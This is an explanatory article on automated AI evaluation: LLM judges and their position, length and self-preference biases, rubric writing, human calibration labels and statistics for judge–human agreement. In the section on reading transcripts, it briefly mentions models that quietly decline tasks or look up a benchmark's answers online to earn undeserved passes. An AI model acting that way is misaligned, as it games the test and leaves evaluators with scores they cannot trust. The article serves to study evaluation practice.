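# Human reviewers in automated AI evaluation, and how evaluation results are made interpretable

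## What automated evaluation is and where people enter it

Companies, governments and outside testers evaluate an AI system by giving it tasks and scoring the results. In an automated evaluation, software does the scoring. NAAIMES, a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide for third-party testers called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide calls an evaluation automated if no person directly judges the correctness of individual test items. An item is one unit to score, such as a question with the model's answer or one complete run of an AI agent (a system that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal).

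The main reason to automate evaluation is volume. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers on five criteria and wrote down a reason for each choice. Each comparison took 12 minutes on average. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons would take one person 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, and the developer may want to repeat the evaluation next month for the next version.

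Automated evaluation still leaves people to decide what counts as a good answer, check a sample of the automated judgments, handle the cases automation can't settle, and read the records afterwards. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which of these jobs people did and how well they did them.

### From test items to a published number

Automated evaluation usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Software sends each item to the AI system being tested, called the evaluated model, and stores the output. This is a reply if the system is a chatbot, or a transcript if it is an agent, meaning the full record of its messages, tool calls and results. Outputs vary between attempts, so testers often run each item several times.

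A scorer then turns every output into a number, most often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The simplest scorer is exact match, which compares the answer with a stored reference answer and suits multiple-choice questions. Computer code can be scored with unit tests, small programs that run the code and check its behaviour. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, a repair passes only if the failing tests now succeed and nothing that worked before has broken. These scorers are cheap to run and reproducible, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends them wherever the task allows.

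They are also rigid. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found several faults, including a scorer that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". With the benchmark repaired and less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%. The guide doesn't separate the effect of the grading faults from that of the other changes, so the case doesn't show how much the rigid matching alone lowered the score.

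The last step is to average the item scores, which gives the figure reported on leaderboards and in product announcements. Testers must also choose how to score repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times out of three about 42% of the time, and at least once in three about 98% of the time. Testers use both figures, for different purposes, and the same agent can look unreliable or nearly perfect depending on which one they report.

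*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, places this pipeline after the choice of objectives and benchmarks and before the analysis and reporting of results. NIST also warns that evaluations of this type cannot meet every objective.

### What an LLM judge receives and returns

Many outputs, such as a news summary or advice to a patient, have no reference string to match and no test to run. For these, testers use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score, label or compare the evaluated model's outputs. The prompt contains the original question, the output, a description of what counts as good, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a verdict in a fixed format that software can read, often with a short written reason, called a rationale. Testers can adapt the judge to a new task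 by changing only the prompt.

The approach spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named it and tested it systematically. The paper describes three forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. The number of pairings grows quickly, from 15 per question for six models to 190 for twenty. Single-answer grading avoids this, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift with a different judge.

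A more recent form is rubric-based judging, in which the judge answers yes or no to each criterion on a list, called a rubric, and software adds up the results (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). The criteria often have points attached. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

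Zheng and colleagues named two benefits of LLM judges, scalability and explainability. They had substantial evidence that a judge could stand in for people. GPT-4, then the strongest model available, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They had less evidence for explainability. They noted that a judge writes out its reasons and gave an example judgement. Whether such reasons help a reader spot a wrong verdict is a separate question.

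### The judge's known biases

The same 2023 paper found that judges favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers in their own style. Later work has kept returning to these three tendencies.

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its verdict. Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of very similar answers and swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, and most judges favoured the first answer. Newer judges vary widely. Among the twelve that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, an average of 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap, with 31.1% for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B and 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half, and the difference ranged from 0.002 to 0.192 across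 21 judges. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins both times, though the problem doesn't arise when a judge sees one answer at a time.

Evidence conflicts on whether AI judges favor longer answers. A 2023 test padded answers by rephrasing the items of a list without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, GPT-4 only 8.7%. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (below 0.011), and concluded that the problem has shrunk a great deal, at least under the one pairwise prompt they used. But Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap grew to 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Four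 judges appear in both of the two later studies, so newer models can't fully explain the conflicting results. The test questions and measurement method probably matter more, so testers have reason to check the effect of length on their own items.

Own-style bias is harder to establish, because a model that prefers its own answers may simply have written the better ones. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave themselves higher win rates than people did, but had too little data to call this bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) showed that comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families can be badly misleading, because the result mostly reflects how good the judge's family is. On that comparison, the Qwen models looked strongly biased and the Yi models hardly at all. The study therefore compared the support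 each candidate received from its own family's judge with the support the same candidate received from other judges. By that measure, all four families tested, all older open models, favoured their own family's models by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Yes-or-no criteria don't remove the effect. Pombal and colleagues found it even with criteria that a program can verify, and on HealthBench it moved models' scores by up to 10 points. That figure is rough because the reference for comparison was a majority vote of five LLM judges rather than human verdicts. None of these four 2026 studies includes a judge released after March 2026, so the size of each bias may well differ in current models.

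### An example: 10,000 answers and 300 human labels

Suppose a company collects its model's answers to 10,000 different questions. An LLM judge checks every answer against a rubric and passes 6,000 of them, so the automated score is 60%. The company can also pay people to label 300 of the answers, drawn at random. A human label is a person's verdict on an item, and it is the standard for assessing the judge. The judge will have passed about 180 of the 300 answers and failed about 120.

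With 10,000 answers, the random choice of questions has little effect on the result. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions, extends about one percentage point either side of the 60% pass rate. But that calculation treats every verdict as correct. If the judge passes bad answers more often than it fails good ones, the 60% is too high. Judge bias is the gap between the judge's average and the average that human labels would give, and judging another 10,000 answers would not reduce it.

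The 300 human labels don't have that problem, assuming the people are right, but so few labels would, on their own, leave a margin of error of about five and a half points either side. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats this arrangement as a two-stage sample in which the judge rates everything, people rate a part, and the machine ratings support the human ones without replacing them. Formulas exist for combining the two sets of ratings into one corrected score.

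### Before, beside and after the run

People first enter before the judge scores anything, when they write the rubric and any reference answers. In doing so, they decide questions such as whether a correct answer that omits an important warning should pass. Anthropic suggests that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a well-specified task. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that people should commit to their criteria before the machine offers suggestions, then see how those criteria work on real cases while they can still change them.

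Alongside the run, people label a calibration set, a small set of items that have both a human label and the automated judge's verdict. NAAIMES calls for this check on a representative sample whenever a machine does the scoring. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse data, three people judged 450 answers, 150 each, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 419. Of the other 31, the judge had passed 22 answers that the people considered wrong and failed 9 that they considered right, so its mistakes leaned towards leniency. However, because only one person checked each answer, a reviewer's mistake can't be distinguished from the judge's. To guard against this, the protocol in *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests systems where people and AI agents work together, has two reviewers label each sampled item separately and a third settle their disagreements,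 which at least doubles the labelling.

Escalation, which also happens alongside the run, means passing an item that the judge is unsure of to a stronger judge or a person. It requires some signal of doubt. Anthropic and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) both advise a simple one, which is to let the judge return "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. If the judge in the example returned "Unknown" for 500 of the 10,000 answers, its coverage, the share it decides without escalation, would be 95%. Human verdicts on those 500 can't replace the 300 random labels, because the 500 are all hard cases and don't show how often the judge is wrong when it seems sure.

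Afterwards, people read transcripts. NAAIMES recommends starting with failed runs and odd outputs, which may show that the model misread the instructions, broke a formatting rule or declined the task without saying so. Readers may also find undeserved passes, for instance where the model looked up the benchmark's answers online. Someone then has to decide whether the score supports a claim about these questions only or one about how the model will perform in use.

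This order holds for a single run. In practice the steps repeat, because a fault found in a transcript often leads to a new rubric. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which automated scoring runs continuously while people periodically audit samples or refine the rubric.

### Measuring a system and approving its actions

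The phrase "human in the loop" also covers a quite different task. For example, an AI customer-service agent may need an employee's approval to issue a refund. The employee's job is to stop bad refunds, so they must see every request that needs approval before the money moves.

A reviewer who labels 300 of 10,000 answers is producing an estimate, so they can work from a sample and do it weeks later. One wrong label among the 300 shifts the human pass rate by a third of a percentage point, whereas a person who wrongly approves a refund sends it out. *HAS-Bench* includes both kinds of people, some as participants in the systems under test and others as auditors of the LLM judge. Evidence that people are good at one of these jobs is weak evidence that they are good at the other.

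### Two levels of interpretability

An evaluation result is interpretable if a reader can tell what it means, though in AI research "interpretability" usually refers to understanding a model's inner workings. A result can be interpretable or uninterpretable at two levels.

Evaluation results need to be interpretable at two levels, the single verdict and the published score. A developer who wants to know why the judge failed a particular answer needs the answer, the criterion it missed, any reference answer and perhaps the judge's rationale. Someone reading a published score of 60% needs to know where the questions came from, how large the judge's bias is and how wide the confidence interval is. They also need to know whether the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. NAAIMES considers a mean score useful for headline comparisons but insufficient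 alone, and asks testers to keep full logs of both the evaluated model and the judge.

A result can be clear at one level and obscure at the other. When the CORE-Bench scorer rejected "96.12", anyone could see that the strings didn't match, but the resulting 42% was a poor guide to what the model could do. The reverse is also possible. With 300 good human labels, the company in the example could correct its 60% and give a range that reflects its uncertainty, without knowing why the judge failed answer 4,217.

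## People who set the criteria and reference answers

A pass rate of 60% depends first on what counts as a pass, which people decide before the judge scores any answers. For example, a user asks a public benefits chatbot whether they can get help with their heating bills. The answer is right that they qualify, includes where to apply and is easy to read, but it leaves out the deadline, which is three weeks away. Two teams have written different rubrics for this question.

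| Criterion | Does the answer meet it? | Points in rubric A | Points in rubric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States correctly whether the user qualifies | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| Says where to apply | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Uses plain language | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the application deadline | No | (no such criterion) | 6 |
| Score | | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |

The two scores differ by 37.5 points even if the LLM judge is right about every criterion. *PReMISE* (2026) describes the same judge with two different rubrics as two different evaluators. A better judge wouldn't settle which score is right, because that depends on what the chatbot is for. Someone who knows that late applicants get nothing will probably choose rubric B.

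### From reading outputs to a fixed text

Rubric writers usually do best to start by reading a sample of real outputs, since most people find it easier to recognise a fault than to list every possible fault in advance. But if every answer in the sample leaves out the deadline, nothing they read will remind them that there is one. This is a good reason for an expert to also write a reference answer from the official rules.

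Next they draft the criteria. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, experts first agreed on common standards for requirements that come up repeatedly, then wrote specific criteria for each case. Each criterion had to be checkable from the answer alone. By that rule, "Says that the deadline is 28 February" is a better criterion than "Gives the correct deadline", which would require the judge to know the date.

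Rubric writers then test the draft on answers that differ from each other. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives an invented example in which a user asks for a column of totals on one sheet of a workbook, with the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric requires a column labelled Total, correct sums and no changes elsewhere, but testing it on three attempts reveals gaps that are easy to miss. An attempt that uses formulas and one that pastes in the same numbers as constants both meet the criterion for correct sums, although the constants will be wrong as soon as a monthly figure changes. A third attempt restyles a header on another sheet, and the rubric writer has to decide whether that counts as a change.

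A second expert can find problems that the first has stopped noticing. In *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, one expert drafted the criteria, points and grading rules for a group of six tasks. Another applied the draft to all six, looking for missing steps and conflicts with the reference answers. The two resolved their differences and finalized the text before the experimental runs. Building the whole benchmark of 120 tasks, including the case files and reference answers, took about 1,200 person-hours, or ten hours per task.

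Freezing the rubric's text keeps scores comparable and stops a developer from adjusting the criteria after seeing which model is ahead. If someone later finds a serious fault, the safest course is to publish a new version and score every model again.

### Criteria that change during grading

All this assumes that people can know their criteria before they grade, and the best-known evidence against that comes from Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners, all experienced in building products on language models, use a tool called EvalGen. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for the outputs of GPT-3.5, which had picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, which the participants could edit, and wrote several candidate checks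 for each. Meanwhile, the participants graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched those grades.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the study calls criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of fault, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most were. One participant gave a thumbs down to some outputs they didn't believe were bad, only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Such labels reflect a standard the person no longer holds, so they would make a poor calibration set.

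The change from "all" to "most" may mean that the participants learned what mattered to them, or that they lowered the standard to fit what the model could do. The study can't show which explanation is right, and a lowered standard would be a real problem for an evaluation. For example, a reviewer who has read fifty answers that leave out a deadline may start to think of the deadline as optional.

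Nine people working on one short task is also a small basis for a general claim. Their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs, but they did not test it. Reviewers can still follow the practical advice with little effort by grading a small batch first, revising the rubric, and then grading the same batch again under the final wording. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

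The same paper has some evidence that having people choose the criteria is worth the effort. On 100 product descriptions, a fully automatic system wrote nine checks, which caught 49% of the bad outputs. When people chose the criteria, four checks caught 73%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On a set of medical transcripts, the two methods did equally well, though the method with human input needed three checks instead of five. The researchers themselves chose the criteria in this comparison.

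### An expert-written benchmark in detail

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public collections of expert rubrics, which the data company Scale AI built for questions about law and finance. Of the 182 contributors, those in law held a law degree, and those in finance had a master's degree, a chartered analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote 1,100 tasks, many based on questions that clients ask, and 10 to 30 criteria for each task, 19,356 in total.

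Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, and negative weights mark things a good answer should not contain. To keep the numbers consistent, the expert first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level. The score for one answer is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose rubric B also had a criterion "Gives a wrong deadline" with a weight of −8. An answer that gave the wrong date but got everything else right would score (10 − 8) ÷ 16, or 12.5%, compared with 62.5% for the answer that doesn't mention a deadline. The lower score seems sensible, since a user given the wrong date probably won't look up the right one, as a user given no date might.

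The instructions required each criterion to be correct, objective and self-contained, and to test only one thing. Together, the criteria had to cover everything a perfect answer needs without overlapping. A second expert reviewed and edited every task, software checked the criteria against the writing rules, and reviewers read a random subset. At the end, independent experts marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" with a reason, and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

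That is a good result, but at that rate experts would dispute about 1,200 of the 19,356 criteria. The check is also better at finding bad criteria than missing ones, because an expert reviewing a list item by item has little reason to look for what isn't on it. Some criteria also broke the rule that each should test only one thing. In the sample rubric that Akyürek and colleagues print, for a question about bank liquidity, one criterion gives 10 points only if the answer states all four listed steps, and another gives 7 points for any two of six tactics.

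"Expert-reviewed" rubrics may also include text that no expert approved. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, 71 experts examined draft rubrics with 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about 12 for every 100 criteria. The developers then adapted the rubrics and selected among the criteria without another round of human review.

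### Errors that come from the rubric

Combining several requirements into one criterion can change scores substantially. Suppose rubric B had combined eligibility and the deadline into one 12-point criterion. The answer in the example would score 4 of 16, or 25%, if the criterion required both, and 100% if it required at least one.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured this effect on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark with 1,135 physician-written criteria. They split each bundled criterion into separate ones with equal shares of the points, then had the same judge regrade the same answers. Splitting criteria that asked for "at least one of" several things lowered the scores of the affected conversations by 8 to 16 points, depending on the answering model and the judge. Splitting those that asked for "all of" them raised scores by about 19 points. The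 two effects partly cancelled out across the whole benchmark. Six models' scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and their ranking did not change under either of two judges. So bundling matters little for choosing the best model, but it could mislead someone who needs a model to reach a fixed threshold. The original wording isn't necessarily wrong, since a physician may mean that any one of three warnings is enough.

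Missing criteria are a more serious problem. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took a model's answers to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose, leaving the rest unchanged. A judge then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. On all three benchmarks, the two versions most often got the same score. Counting ties as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time on HealthBench, compared with 50% by chance. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, the original's win rate was barely above chance.

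Twelve clinical reviewers looked at 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The study shows that a high rubric score is weak evidence that an answer contains no dangerous mistakes, but it doesn't show how often real answers contain similar errors, because the ones it tested were planted.

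A criterion catches an error only if it concerns the fact that is wrong. In a separate test with model-written rubrics, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts, and the share of tied scores on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%. But nobody can list every false statement in advance. If the chatbot invented a rule that savings don't affect eligibility, it would lose no points under rubric A or rubric B, because neither mentions savings. Checking each claim against web searches flagged roughly three quarters of the errors that the rubrics had missed. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but nobody established how many of those claims were real errors.

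Rubrics can also weight criteria wrongly. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more points to less essential criteria. However, the "expert panel" that decided what was essential consisted of five GPT-5.5 personas. The result therefore shows that the model's judgments of importance differed from those of the human rubric writers, and human ratings would be needed to determine which were right.

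Models look unreliable at finding such faults so far. Aich and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 540 rubrics, most with a planted fault. It diagnosed 57% of them correctly and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. Dixit and Hosseini asked five models which criteria in HealthBench Professional were bundled, and the share flagged ranged from 11% to 30% depending on the model. Having a model write the rubric doesn't avoid the problem. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) concludes that a poor model-written rubric can be worse than none.

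A rubric's wording may itself affect the judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the similarly titled 2023 paper) found that a judge's verdicts could be predicted better than chance from the rubric's text alone. Some of this predictability is expected, because some requirements are harder to meet than others, and the study does not establish a cause.

### The dispute over human judgements as a standard

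Even with a good rubric, testers rely on human labels to check whether the judge applies it correctly. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that these labels may not be a sound basis for that check. Researchers usually defend LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. Measurement theory calls this convergent validity, and it only works if the human scores are already a valid measure of the quality in question. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found that studies often didn't define the qualities people were asked to rate, or gave vague instructions. If people were rating different things, it is unclear what a judge that correlates with them has measured.

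Their main example is SummEval, a set of news summaries with human scores. The original annotators saw five summaries at a time and rated the fluency of the sentences from 1 to 5. Three later papers compared LLM judges' scores with the human scores. One used its own definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. The third gave no definition.

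This is stronger evidence that the comparison was careless than that people can't judge fluency. Clear definitions, examples and a second expert would fix much of the problem. The stronger objection is that people can understand the question and still disagree, as they often do about hate speech, and a single "correct" label then hides a real difference of opinion.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reply that testers can record the disagreement and model it. They point out that the usual format, in which each person must pick one verdict, loses information. Imagine ten reviewers of the benefits answer. Six think that only a fail is reasonable, and four could accept either verdict. If those four happen to choose "fail", the result is unanimous. If they choose "pass", the reviewers look split, although nobody's opinion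 is different. Guerdan and colleagues describe the process as

O = F × E × θ

where θ is the distribution of people's considered views, E describes slips of attention, F describes how people choose when they have to pick one option, and O is the set of labels the tester sees. Their remedy is to ask people to mark every verdict they find reasonable, which removes F. In a test with five LLM judges rating toxic comments, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. That is a large difference, but it comes from a single dataset.

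The reply works only if the disagreement reflects real differences between annotators, and there is some evidence that it does. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), individual annotators differed from each other in stable ways, which random error would not produce. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large differences between pools of annotators on individual items, so the choice of annotators also matters. But *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with people mainly on texts that also divide people, and it traces much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the text or the coding instructions. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), most methods for modelling disagreement focus on differences between annotators and rarely represent the wording of the instructions. Such methods could treat disagreement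 caused by a badly worded question as a difference in perspective.

Rewriting the criterion is therefore a sensible first step. The benefits office can decide whether an answer without a deadline should fail and write that down, which should remove most disagreement about it. People may still disagree about whether the answer sounds condescending, however carefully someone words the question. In that case, the share of people who find it condescending is a better record than a majority vote.

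### Dietz's division of labour

Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire thinks evaluators often ask people for the wrong thing. The university's paper *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* criticises two common arrangements. In one, a person sees the LLM judge's verdict and corrects it, which tends to pull them towards that verdict. In the other, a person grades answers independently, which avoids the pull, but they have to reduce a long answer to a single score without help, and people will do that differently.

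Dietz proposes that people write down the facts an answer must contain, called nuggets, and that an LLM only check whether each one is there. Information retrieval researchers have used nuggets for about two decades, but assessors had to match them to the answers by hand, which was expensive. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a prototype tool that leaves the matching to an LLM.

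The expert reads outputs in random order, with system names hidden, and highlights important passages or types notes. In the paper's example, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and notes that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime. The model helps only after this step, turning the note into a clear question that it can use to check every output. The expert can edit the question and marks the nugget as "must have", "should have" or "avoid". Before committing to it, the expert sees which passages in the other outputs would match, and can reword a nugget that matches too much or too little. Finally, the expert checks whether the resulting ranking of systems makes sense and whether the low-ranked ones really lack useful information.

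For the benefits question, the deadline would be a "must have" and a wrong date would be an "avoid". If an answer failed, anyone could see which fact was missing and who had required it, which they couldn't learn from a score alone.

Nuggets have mostly the same weaknesses as other rubrics. A list of them can't cover errors that nobody expected, and an expert who works from highlighted passages may overlook a fact that every system left out. There is also pressure to automate the writing of nuggets. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which Dietz co-authored, generates them automatically, although the paper on the annotation tool warns that letting a model propose nuggets weakens the protection against models grading models by their own standards. That paper reports no measurements, so it is still unknown whether experts who write nuggets produce more accurate evaluations than experts who grade answers independently.

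## Measuring whether the judge agrees with people

To validate an LLM judge, testers draw a random calibration set, have people label it under the final rubric without seeing the judge's verdicts, and run the judge on the same items with the prompt it will use in the real evaluation. If they rewrite the prompt based on the results, they need newly labeled items for the final check, because a prompt tuned on one set of items tends to perform better on those items than on others.

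In the running example, the judge passed 180 of the 300 sampled answers. Suppose the human reviewers passed only 150, and the two sets of verdicts compare like this:

| | People say good | People say bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 114 | 120 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the judge's label matches the human one, here (144 + 114) ÷ 300, or 86%. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes (144 of 150, or 96%), and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails (114 of 150, or 76%). The agreement rate alone doesn't show that this judge is six times as likely to pass a bad answer as to fail a good one. Because the judge wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly fails, its pass rate is 60% and the human one is 50%, a judge bias of 10 points.

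Some agreement would also happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that researchers have long used to compare human raters, removes that part:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the agreement rate, and pₑ is the agreement rate expected if the judge and the people each kept their own totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random. In the example, pₑ is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

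### When most answers are good

Suppose 90% of the answers are good and the judge passes everything, so every model it scores gets full marks. It agrees with people on 90% of the items, more than the 86% above. But pₑ is also 0.9 (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1), so kappa is 0. Sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 0%.

A judge that passed 90% of answers at random would have an agreement rate of 82% and, again, a kappa of about 0. Its average would be correct for this model, but it would also pass 90% of the answers from a model that got half of them wrong. A small judge bias on one model is therefore weak evidence that the judge can tell good answers from bad.

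Kappa has its own drawback, because it depends on the mix of good and bad answers. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are good and 0.59 when 90% are. Sensitivity and specificity don't shift with the mix in this way, so they are usually better to report, along with the number of labels behind each. If 90% of the answers are good, a sample of 300 labeled answers will include only about 30 bad ones. A specificity of 76% measured on those 30 would have a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with about 7 points if half the 300 were bad.

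### People as the yardstick

People also disagree with each other, and how often they do depends heavily on the task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that pairs of human annotators chose the same label 86% of the time for sentiment in restaurant reviews, 66% for comparisons of two chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, and 33% when choosing among 16 possible relationships between two words. (The MT-Bench figure is lower than the 80% or so in the original 2023 paper, probably because the newer figure treats a tie as a third option.) A judge that matches a person 66% of the time is about as good as a second person on the chatbot comparisons, but much worse than a second person on the restaurant reviews.

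Testers often compare the judge with the majority vote of several people. But *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual annotators also depart from the majority. Even a person would therefore not get a perfect score, and testers can't tell whether a judge's score is good unless they also measure this human ceiling.

A judge that is only as accurate as a person can look better if its agreement with the majority of several people is compared with the agreement between two people. If three people and a judge each give the right verdict on 80% of yes-or-no items, with unrelated mistakes, any two of the people will agree on 68% of items. The majority of the three will be right on about 90% of items, so the judge will agree with the majority on about 74%.

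### Tests for replacing a human annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror's alternative annotator test avoids this mistake and ends in a yes or a no. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too. The tester then leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person matches more of the remaining people. This gives two shares:

- ρ(judge), the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person
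- ρ(person), the share of items on which the person does at least as well as the judge

Ties count towards both ρ(judge) and ρ(person). The judge wins against that person if a t-test shows that ρ(judge) is greater than ρ(person) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. The tester repeats this for each person, correcting for running several tests, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

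The result depends heavily on the allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts. Suppose that on 100 items an expert matches the other experts better than the judge does on 18, the judge does better on 12, and they tie on 70. The judge then does at least as well as the expert on 82% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 88%. With ε at 0.2 the judge wins, although the expert was closer more often. With ε at 0.1 it doesn't, because 100 items are too few to establish that the gap is smaller than 0.1. Passing therefore means that the judge is good enough given how much cheaper it is than a human annotator. A tester who needs it to be as good as an expert should use a smaller allowance and more items.

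The original experiments tested six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some form of prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. The results also show that raw accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge can replace a person. Gemini 1.5 Pro just passed on the word relationships, though it matched the majority on only 39% of items. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of the MT-Bench items but failed, even with a larger allowance. Results also varied within a single dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on questions about colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

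The test needs the same people to label every item, which often isn't practical. Eleven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected don't meet this requirement. Their version, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror helped to develop, needs only three labels per item, and these can come from different people each time. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters, to measure how well the three human labels agree. It then replaces one label at random with the judge's and measures again. By repeating this on resampled items, the tester can see whether any loss of agreement is reliably within a margin, by default 10% of the human disagreement. If people have an alpha of 0.60, for example, the margin allows the mixed panel's alpha to fall to 0.56.

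In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. One check on real data used images with known correct labels. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

### Results for recent judges

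Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. Using each judge's best prompt raised this to 47%, though choosing the best of several prompts on the same labels inflates the result. With their best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. The table gives alpha for six of the text datasets under the standard prompt.

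| Task (dataset) | Three people | Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Quality of news summaries (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Moral judgements of real-life anecdotes (Scruples) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Persuasiveness (Persuasion) | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Preference between chatbot answers (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
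| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

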